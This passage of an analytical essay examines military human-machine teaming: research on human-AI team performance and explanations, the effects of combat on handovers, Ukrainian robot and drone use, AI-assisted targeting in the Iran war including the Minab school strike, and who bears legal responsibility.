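Giving each party a different part of the job may work better. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* describes MAGIC CARPET, which helps US Navy pilots land on aircraft carriers. The pilot maintains the flight path while the computer makes hundreds of small adjustments, so the pilot makes fewer than ten corrections and neither has to decide whether to accept the other's answer. This division of labour seems sensible, but the commentary gives no landing scores for the computer alone, so it doesn't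 show that the team outperforms either party alone. Laboratory evidence for this approach is also limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer review's more favourable result is a correlation, which other features of those experiments might explain.

#### How far the results apply to armed forces

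Individual results varied greatly around both averages, so neither average predicts how a particular military team will perform. Many participants were students or online workers doing short tasks. The 2024 review also excluded jobs that a person or an AI cannot do alone, which are some of the best reasons for forming a team. For example, a soldier cannot watch 80 drones without software, so there is no meaningful score for the soldier alone. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), written for the US Army, cautions that civilian experience will need "substantial contextualization" before armed forces can use it.

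The 2026 review has its own weaknesses. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers and a different company's model each checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The model found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size in its sample, but Vaccaro and colleagues consider their checks too small to establish reliability. The review also includes only peer-reviewed work. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used older models than those in service in late 2026. The shortfall shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments, but it remains statistically significant.

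### Do explanations help?

Many policy reviews call for explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output. The usual argument, made in the Brookings commentary, is that operators are less likely to trust a machine they do not understand, and that developers who cannot tell why it failed may be unable to prevent the next failure. An explanation can also reveal a mistake that happened to produce a good result. In the commentary's hypothetical example, software confuses two buildings and selects the wrong one for an airstrike, but that building also contains enemy fighters. Without an explanation, everyone would consider the strike a success and the fault would remain.

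Ryseff disagrees that explanations make teams effective. He writes that experiments have repeatedly shown that explanations make people more likely to defer to AI without making the team more accurate. One reason he gives is that people tend to believe others unless they notice signs of deception, and a machine shows none of the usual signs. The other is that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, not how to reach the right one. In his view, an explanation will simply impress people who cannot work out the answer and is unnecessary for those who can.

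The 2024 meta-analysis supports half of this claim. Across its experiments, explanations made no significant difference to performance, whether Vaccaro and colleagues compared the team with people alone or with whichever of the person or machine performed better alone. They suggested that researchers give explanations less attention. But the analysis measured performance rather than deference, so it cannot confirm that explanations made people more compliant.

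Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Most participants had received no outcome feedback, meaning that no one told them the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

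Teams scored 0.31 below the better of the person or machine alone when participants received explanations without feedback, and 0.30 above when they received both. This suggests that explanations help people who have learned which kinds of explanation accompany correct answers. But the 0.30 figure comes from only 24 results, and its range of plausible values includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may have produced the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

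The 2026 meta-analysis also complicates Ryseff's claim. With generative AI, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, and it does not show that people used better judgement. A participant who always followed the AI, without judging for themselves, would have raised their score from 55 to 73 per cent on the hotel reviews but lowered it from 81 to 73 per cent on the birds. Explanations that only make people defer more to the AI will therefore look helpful when the AI is more accurate than the person and harmful when it is less accurate.

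Ryseff's second reason does not account for people who can check an answer they had no time to produce. In the DASH trial with the infrared weapon, an officer might have needed 16 minutes to write three plans. If the software had listed the sensor each weapon relied on and the assumed weather, an officer who knew that cloud blocks infrared could have rejected the plan in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the plan suited the commander's intent would have been much less useful. Experiments to settle the matter need to test these two kinds of explanation separately, because only the first gives the officer a fact to check.

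Ryseff proposes letting people practise with prototype machines in realistic exercises until they have a feel for the machines' strengths and weaknesses. This fits well with Berger and colleagues' caution that people learn poorly when feedback is late or unreliable. In war, a targeting officer may not find out for weeks, if ever, whether a strike hit the right building, but the instructors in an exercise know the answer and can give it the same day.

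## What does combat do to a human-machine team?

Combat takes away time, a working link, the operator's attention and a common picture of events, all of which a human-machine team needs. The central objection in the review by Rickli and colleagues is that teaming depends on conditions soldiers are unlikely to have when a team would be most useful. They cite critics of a 2023 Palantir demonstration in which a language-model tool helped manage a battle without any of the friction of a real one.

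### Jamming, stress and overload

Jamming stops the operator from seeing what the machine's sensors pick up and stops the machine from receiving corrections or new tasks. Both keep following the last plan they shared, which suits the situation less and less as the fight goes on.

Field evidence suggests that losing a link does this kind of damage. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian forces in Ukraine from using Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged that the block was already weakening Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. It did not expect the block to stop attacks closer to the front, and Russian forces were already turning to mesh networks, in which each radio passes signals on to the next. A pilot who loses the picture has the same problem whether a company has switched off the service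 or an enemy has jammed the signal.

The evidence on stress is weaker. In a 2023 article quoted by Rickli and colleagues, J. Johnson argues that people are more likely to defer to a machine when a situation is demanding, hurried and stressful. In one laboratory study, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants made estimates from tissue samples with advice from an AI. Their agreement with the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The difference is small, and the researchers write only that reliance "may" intensify.

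*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that participants under time pressure relied more on the AI, used its advice less appropriately and became less accurate. When threatened with losing money, participants also became less accurate, but they spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision and 10 per cent longer considering the advice. Soldiers usually face high stakes and short deadlines together, and it is hard to predict from these results which would have the stronger effect.

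Neither experiment put anyone in danger, so the claim that soldiers defer more to machines under fire is largely an inference. The Patriot shootings of 2003 are consistent with it, but the Army had told the crews to rely on the automatic mode, and they might have done so even when calm.

Overload matters most when a machine reaches its limit and has to pass the task to a person. Engineers call a smooth transfer a "graceful handoff". The software must detect when it is reaching its limit, and the person must be alert enough to understand the problem and take over safely. Rickli and colleagues doubt that an operator in intense combat would have the time or mental capacity to do this. They give no handover times, so an invented case may help to show what could take up the time.

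### One handover, second by second

Suppose one operator in a dugout supervises three ground robots. One is driving itself along a track with a wounded soldier aboard. Its software cannot determine whether a dark patch ahead is a puddle or a crater, so the robot stops and sends an alert. An enemy attack drone will arrive 35 seconds later. The best choice is to reverse behind a wall, which takes ten seconds.

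| Event | Seconds after the stop, quiet exercise | Seconds after the stop, under fire |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the operator's screen | 1 | 3 |
| Operator notices it | 2 | 11 |
| Video from the robot opens | 4 | 15 |
| Operator understands the problem | 9 | 24 |
| Operator decides to reverse | 11 | 28 |
| Order reaches the robot | 12 | 30 |
| Robot is behind the wall | 22 | 40 |

In the exercise, the robot reaches safety 13 seconds before the drone arrives, but under fire it is five seconds too late because the order takes 18 seconds longer to reach it. The poor radio link accounts for only five of those seconds. The other 13 are added because the operator is steering another robot away from shelling when the alert comes, and then has to work out where this one is and why it has stopped. A faster onboard computer would not reduce the operator's delay.

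Suppose the alert included a proposal to reverse, and the operator approved it as soon as the video opened, without studying the picture. The robot would be behind the wall after 27 seconds, in time to escape. Deferring to a machine under pressure can therefore be a reasonable gamble or a lapse, depending on how often its proposals are right. If the software had instead proposed driving on and the patch had been a crater, approving the proposal just as quickly would have stranded the wounded soldier.

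The operator could also have set a rule before the mission that the robot should return to its last cover if no order comes within five seconds. The robot would then be safe after 15 seconds without a handover. But it would go back just as promptly if other soldiers were walking behind it. Setting the rule in advance lets the operator decide calmly rather than in a hurry, but with less information than they would have during the mission.

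### Why the air is easier than land or sea

Rickli and colleagues expected teaming to spread fastest in air forces. An aircraft at altitude meets few obstacles, and engineers can model its surroundings fairly well. Air forces are also used to complicated interactions between people and demanding machines.

On land, software has to cope with far more kinds of terrain and situations, and an enemy has more ways to fool it. Even a robot that a person steers is hard to handle. Long before the war in Ukraine, American bomb-disposal teams struggled to judge depth through a video feed while driving robots over broken ground and coordinating with others, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

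The sea has fewer obstacles, but radio waves travel poorly through water, so it is hard to stay in contact with a submerged vehicle. Rickli and colleagues add that ships have limited room for storing data and power.

These arguments rest on physical conditions, and American programmes have so far followed the predicted order, with uncrewed wingmen further along than the robot platoon. But the advantage applies to aircraft that fly high. A small attack drone flying close to the treetops near the front has to deal with branches, camouflage and jamming, much as a ground robot does.

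### Robots and sea drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience seems to contradict the forecast for land by Rickli and colleagues, who did not foresee such large growth in the use of ground robots. The number of Ukrainian units using them for missions rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 by March 2026, The Insider reports.

But people still do most of the driving. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study found that soldiers steered the robots by remote control in a December 2024 assault near Lyptsi. CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and attack targets entirely by itself. Ground robots have spread quickly because Ukraine left the hardest task, making sense of the terrain, to human operators. The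 reviewers underestimated the demand for ground robots, but they may still be right about autonomy on land.

Remotely controlled robots depend on their communications link. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that Starlink is the standard way for Ukraine's army to drive ground robots remotely, yet the robots come without terminals, so units have to fit their own. A soldier named Eugene told CEPA, an American think tank, that trees interfere with the signal and heavy jamming can cut it completely, so his unit also uses Wi-Fi bridges, fibre-optic lines and mesh networks. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, writes that land drones are harder to jam than aerial ones, though by Eugene's account they can still be jammed.

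Eugene also described a robot that brought a wounded soldier out along an open road, and guessed that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. This is one soldier's impression of one very dangerous route, not a failure rate for ground robots in general, but it helps explain why stories of successful missions are a poor guide to the odds of success.

A Ukrainian commander told CNN that his unit took a Russian position in the summer of 2025 using only robots and drones, and that two Russians surrendered to machines whose pilot was miles away. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes his claim that this was a first in history as hard to corroborate. The commander's army corps also says that one robot armed with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with light maintenance and a fresh battery every two days.

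Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute doubts that ground robots can generally hold territory, and compares them to tanks without infantry. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes robots that drive up to a dugout, open fire and withdraw, which is a shorter and simpler job than holding territory. In November 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, without soldiers, toward Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe thinks the next 28 might get through.

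Such assaults keep people out of the danger zone but still need many people to support them. UNITED24 Media reports that, after one near Kupiansk, the Ukrainian unit responsible said dozens of planners, operators, engineers, mechanics and communications specialists had worked on it. In 2024, the Ukrainian General Staff estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. That figure comes from a model, and War on the Rocks cautions that it applies to a fairly static front with repeated supply routes. An army fighting far from home would have to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications.

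The record at sea is stronger. Kirichenko reports that Ukrainian naval drones have sunk or damaged more than a dozen Russian warships and forced the rest of the Black Sea Fleet to leave occupied Crimea. Naval drones armed with missiles have also shot down helicopters. These successes fit the argument about terrain, because a warship on open water is a large target with little cover. They are weaker evidence about teamwork, because an operator can steer a boat into a ship with little help from the machine.

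### Is autonomy the answer?

Supporters of autonomy reply that a machine that can finish a job alone doesn't need a link to its operator. The best field evidence is terminal guidance on small attack drones in Ukraine. A pilot flies the drone by video and picks the target, then software steers the last stretch, where jamming is often worst.

CSIS estimates that this raises the hit rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, so crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The estimate comes from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled comparison, and crews may save the better drones for targets they expect to hit, which would inflate the gain. Even half the reported gain would be very useful to a unit that has lost its radio link.

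The software reduces human control because once the link is gone, nobody can call the drone off if a civilian walks into view. A person also still has to find the target. CSIS says that recognition models are designed to see through camouflage, but Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

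Terminal guidance overcomes jamming because the machine can do without its operator for a few seconds. It can do so because it only has to keep one object in the centre of the picture and fly toward it. The robot in front of the dark patch has a much less well-defined task. The more a machine does alone, the more of their part people have to do beforehand, in choosing where to send it and what it may attack, and the more a unit needs to be able to carry on without the machine.

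The other reply is that machines can relieve overload. In the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Adam Ropelewski argues that AI can lighten the mental burden on commanders and their staffs, but warns that leaders who rely on it too much may lose initiative. In an example from the war with Iran, The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time it took to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

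This is a commander's account without published data, but crews were plausibly safer. A warning about a missile battery is short, and a pilot who avoids the area needlessly loses little. Software that produces ten plans may add to a staff officer's workload, because the officer has to check them. Whether a machine relieves people depends largely on how much of its output they have to verify.

### Does faster advice leave time to judge it?

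Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) raises a similar worry about missile defence, counter-drone operations and surveillance, where seconds can matter. In missile defence the enemy sets the deadline, but when a staff plans strikes on fixed buildings, its own commanders usually set the pace and can slow down.

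The US Air Force's planning trials illustrate that choice. In the second trial, software wrote ten plans in seconds, while people took 16 minutes to write three. If officers had spent all the time saved on checking the software's plans, they would have had about a minute and a half for each and finished no sooner than the people who wrote their own. Software saves time only to the extent that people check less thoroughly, check fewer plans, or can check plans faster than they can write them.

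Better software would make fewer errors. The U.S. Department of War reports that in one case from that trial, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. A reviewer would then face about one bad plan in ten instead of three, but would still have to check all ten to find it.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Washington Institute. Jessica Dorsey, who studies AI at Utrecht University, compared the opening of the war with the campaign against Islamic State. The US-led coalition took about six months to hit its first 2,000 targets in that campaign, while American forces hit as many in Iran in four days, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Financial Times article. The two campaigns had different aims, so AI does not explain the whole difference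 in pace.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in remarks included in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks for the Iran war. At 40 hours a week, the older method took between 52 and 104 hours of work per target. The one planner, even working 12 hours every day, would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he may have left out reviews by lawyers and other staff. But if his claim is anywhere near correct, that planner cannot have examined much of the evidence behind each target.

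On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. More than 120 members of Congress asked whether Maven had selected the target and whether a person had verified it. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that, according to former officials, the compound had probably been on a list that people had built up over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

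The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. If that is right, an extra hour with the same outdated file would probably not have saved the school. Haste could still have contributed, because a staff with a thousand targets to prepare has less time for optional checks, and it remains unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

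Albergotti also notes that a simple internet search might have revealed the school. Software could run such a search for every target on a list, so a force could use its new speed to check more carefully instead of striking more often. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says that the systems mainly serve to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused pace and scale with victory. A better model would not resolve his criticism, which concerns what commanders asked for.

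None of these accounts includes a record of how long anyone looked at a target. That time matters for judging the team and for deciding who is accountable for a hurried approval. Central Command could settle much of the argument by publishing the review time for each target and the share of recommendations its officers rejected.

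## Who answers when a human-machine team does harm?

International law makes states and people responsible for an unlawful strike, whether or not software helped choose the target. The machine cannot be held responsible. But the people who know about a software fault are often not the ones who can stop a strike, so an investigation may find nobody who had both enough knowledge and enough control to deserve punishment.

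### Four kinds of responsibility

A single strike can raise all four kinds of responsibility in the table, and each has its own test.

| Kind | Who answers | What a court or investigator must find | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke an international obligation | Reparation, such as compensation |
| Individual criminal responsibility | A person who commits, orders or assists a war crime | The act and a guilty state of mind, usually intent and knowledge | Prison |
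| Command responsibility | A commander | Subordinates committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known and failed to prevent or punish it | Prison |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | A breach of duty, which can include carelessness | Reprimand, loss of a post or rank, sometimes a court martial |

A state can be responsible even if no individual soldier is guilty, and it can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. But it is responsible only if it has breached a legal duty. Under the rules summarised in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. An army that checks a target properly and still makes an honest mistake may have breached none of these duties, and the families of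 the dead may then have no legal claim.

Criminal convictions are harder to obtain. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness, meaning that the person knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Someone who carelessly mistakes a hospital for a barracks will often meet neither standard.

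Discipline is therefore the realistic sanction for many targeting mistakes. In October 2015, before Project Maven existed, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's own investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but did not call the attack a war crime because those personnel had not known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges.

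### One strike, five people

Suppose a company sells an army software that proposes buildings as targets by comparing drone images with a database of known military sites. A missile hits a building that the database lists as an ammunition store, killing 19 people. The building has been a clinic for two years. The army has a recent photograph showing ambulances outside, and the attack is not urgent. The strike is unlawful because the army could easily have checked the building and did not.

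The developer knew that the software ignored the age of a record and said so in the manual. The developer could easily have added a date to the screen, but did not know which buildings the army would attack, or how quickly.

American law gives a company some reason to write such a warning and do nothing more. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor is generally not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

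A developer may also have little power once the army has the software. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the White House's June memorandum on AI in national security calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. A company that later discovered the fault could report it and offer a correction, but might not be allowed to switch the software off. Companies have also clashed with armed forces over how their products are used. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight after a dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to place on Claude.

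The tester found that one in eight of the proposed buildings whose records were more than three years old had changed use. The tester could report this and recommend a delay, but could not order one. In the United States, the trial might not be run at all. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Barrier Removal Board, set up under a Pentagon strategy of January 2026, that can waive testing requirements unless they are set by statute.

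The procurement official had read both the manual and the test report and knew more about the fault than anyone in the field, but knew nothing about the coming operation. The official could have refused the software until it displayed dates, but approved it on condition that the next version would display them.

Real officials sometimes accept similar uncertainty. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the product in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report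 shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten answers are weak evidence about the others. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The Pentagon division that helps educate staff about them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

The commander wanted to strike 300 targets in a day. A one-page summary gave the software's accuracy as 96 per cent and left out the result for old records. Forty of the targets had old records, so at a rate of one in eight, about five of them would no longer be military sites. The commander could have ordered fewer strikes or longer checks. Reviewing every target for three minutes took 15 hours of staff time. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 40 targets with old records would have raised the total to just over 26 hours, which two officers could have managed in a day.

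The operator saw a high score and no date, and the next target was waiting. The operator could have rejected the building or asked for a newer photograph, but had no reason to suspect this building more than the others.

The state is clearly responsible for this strike. A criminal case against any of the five would be much weaker because none of them meant to hit a clinic. Even a court that accepted recklessness as enough for guilt would have difficulty convicting, since the official who best understood the risk took no part in the attack. Command responsibility would not apply either, unless the operator or another subordinate committed a crime. The army could discipline the commander, the official or the operator, but an inquiry that starts with the final approval of the target will examine the operator first, because the operator gave it.

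One more line in the summary, giving the tester's result, would have changed this. A commander who had read that result would have accepted about five wrongful strikes to save 11 hours of staff work, which would be strong evidence of recklessness. The way an organisation passes on test results therefore affects both who is to blame and how many mistakes it makes. This gives a badly run army an incentive to keep its commanders ignorant, although the "should have known" standard limits that incentive where subordinates have committed crimes.

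### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that learning machines create a deeper problem than poor communication. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns learning machines in general. In outline, it runs:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented.
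3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007) and added the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers if they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong target, or if it makes choices that they did not determine. It would also be unfair to blame commanders for a choice that was really the machine's. In his view, punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that sending such weapons to war would be unethical.

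The second premise is false in the invented clinic strike, because the software's fault was predictable, the tester had measured it, and several people could have corrected it. The premise is more plausible for a weapon that keeps learning after its tests, or for a language model that its supplier often replaces. Even then, people may be able to predict how often a machine will fail without knowing when. The tester could not have predicted the strike on the clinic but knew that about one old record in eight was wrong.

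#### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

Many critics reject the first premise because people are often responsible for risks they choose to take, even when they can't predict the result. Wood makes a comparison with military dogs, whose handlers are accountable for releasing them even though they cannot know exactly what the dogs will do. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), Balis and O'Neill (2022) cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who makes the related argument that engineers can build AI for accountability and people can then answer for its failures.

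This reply works for risks that someone knew about or should have looked into, but not fully for a weapon that passes every reasonable test and then fails in a way nobody had cause to expect. Punishing the commander who used it would mean punishing someone for bad luck. But the remaining gap may not be unique to AI. An ordinary missile can also veer off course because of a defect no inspection could have found, and people generally call that an accident. Few would say that this possibility makes every use of missiles unjust, so Sparrow's moral premise seems too strong as it stands.

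When an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, compensation is a better response than a search for someone to punish. A state could promise to pay for all such deaths without waiting for proof that the law was broken. This would help the families, but it would do little to deter careless officers, because the money would not come from them.

#### A weapon is not a subordinate

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander answers for soldiers' crimes that he or she should have prevented. Some lawyers have proposed filling the responsibility gap by making commanders answer for autonomous weapons in the same way. Alessandra Spadaro rejects the analogy in *A Weapon Is No Subordinate* (2023) because the doctrine concerns a superior's relationship with other people. It also presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a weapon can neither commit a crime nor be punished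 for one.

On this view, commanders still answer directly for their own decision to use a weapon, and they can still bear command responsibility for a human subordinate who uses it to commit a crime. But the law cannot treat the machine as the offender and the commander as its negligent supervisor. Spadaro's argument is convincing as an account of the existing law. It also shows a danger in calling machines teammates, because the word makes the faulty analogy between machines and human subordinates seem natural.

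#### The wrong person may take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of a technical system that the operator had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Air France crash of 2009.

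Both are civilian, but the operator in the clinic strike is in much the same position. The army gave the operator three minutes and left out the one fact that mattered, yet the operator's name is beside the approval. Patriot crews in 2003 also had little chance to correct a system they had been trained to rely on. In such cases, keeping a person in the loop can make accountability look better than it is. If an organisation wants that person to bear responsibility, it has to give them enough time, information and authority to say no.

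An operator who had seen the ambulances and pressed the button anyway would still deserve blame under Elish's argument, however badly the software was designed. An investigator needs to find out what was on the screen before deciding whether the operator is to blame.

Matthias and Sparrow identified a real problem, but it is probably small for the systems that armed forces use most today. Maven gives recommendations to people who decide, and testers can look for many of its likely faults. With such software, responsibility is more likely to be spread among many people, or assigned to the wrong person, than to be missing. Their argument will matter more if armed forces field weapons that choose their own targets and continue to learn.

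### Human judgment or human control?

Governments have tried to settle who is responsible with short formulas about the human role. The US formula is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

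The word "appropriate" makes the formula flexible. A crew defending a ship against missiles needs a different arrangement from a staff choosing buildings a week ahead, and one fixed rule would suit neither. But an army can also call almost any arrangement appropriate. In the clinic strike, it could argue that three minutes of human review per target was an appropriate level of judgment. The directive also concerns weapon systems, so it fits poorly with software that recommends a target for people to attack with an ordinary missile.

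It is unclear whether the Pentagon has updated its human-judgment rule of 2023. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Oliverio's report of 16 September still treated the 2023 rule as current, which is weak evidence that no public replacement existed by then. The 2023 text remains the latest version whose contents are publicly known.

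The update may change the definitions of autonomous weapons as well as the rule. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that senators were pursuing their own rules, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

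The memorandum promises accountability in general terms. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it will preserve clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command. In Small Wars Journal's summary, the memorandum makes commanders personally accountable for not using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised surveillance. The summary mentions no such personal duty for a strike on the wrong building. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it.

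Another Pentagon document, the targeting doctrine revised without announcement in April 2026, points toward less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the new text describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

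A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing present practice. However, they give an officer little idea of what will count as an appropriate level of judgment in a few years.

Supporters of meaningful human control want a stronger requirement than the American formula. They usually mean that a person must understand the weapon, know enough about the situation and be able to intervene in time. By that standard, the operator who approved the clinic strike probably lacked control, despite having formal authority to reject the target. But nobody has agreed how much understanding or time is enough, so a military lawyer could not use the standard to decide whether six minutes would have been acceptable when three were not.

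Balis and O'Neill consider meaningful human control "no longer an adequate response" to concern about military AI. They reason that AI will spread through every part of command, from planning to logistics, not just into weapons. They argue that more oversight of the technology itself will not prevent its misuse. Commanders and operators need to understand a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs well enough to challenge it, and armed forces have to change their training and command structures to make that possible.

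They are right that the last person in the chain cannot control everything that shaped a recommendation. In the clinic strike, even an operator with excellent training would have lacked the tester's result. But their paper is about trust and command, and it states that it does not deal directly with ethics or law. It builds partly on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence company. It gives good reasons to extend human control to the whole organisation but doesn't offer another way to decide who answers for a death. Dropping the demand for control without replacing it would leave victims worse off.

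### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a five-day review conference, which ended early in the morning of the 21st after overnight talks.

They agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and would recommend what legal force it should have. The instrument could become a binding protocol or remain a statement of good practice. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end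 of 2026. The expert group had agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the conference.

*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. That vote cannot bind the states that object, which include some of those most likely to build the weapons.

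The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This is more precise than a general demand for meaningful human control, because a state could check whether a weapon is designed to attack people. Deciding which weapons are too unpredictable would still be difficult and would depend on test evidence that states prefer to keep secret.

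Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons while talks on a new agreement continue. That agreement might not cover much of current practice, because the talks concern weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Software that recommends targets to an officer does not fit that description, even if the officer approves nearly all of them. A strict treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not have applied to the American targeting process in Iran.

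### Minab: what is established and what is alleged

Sources disagree about how many people died in the US attack on the school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Amnesty International counts 168 dead, a UN fact-finding mission more than 150, and press accounts of the Pentagon's investigation give 123 children. The last figure excludes adults, which explains part of the difference.

Some facts about AI's role are fairly well established. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI helped staff work through large amounts of information while people made the final decisions on what to attack and when. The Minab school stood on land that was once part of a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings there for years, but US databases still listed the site as military, according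 to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

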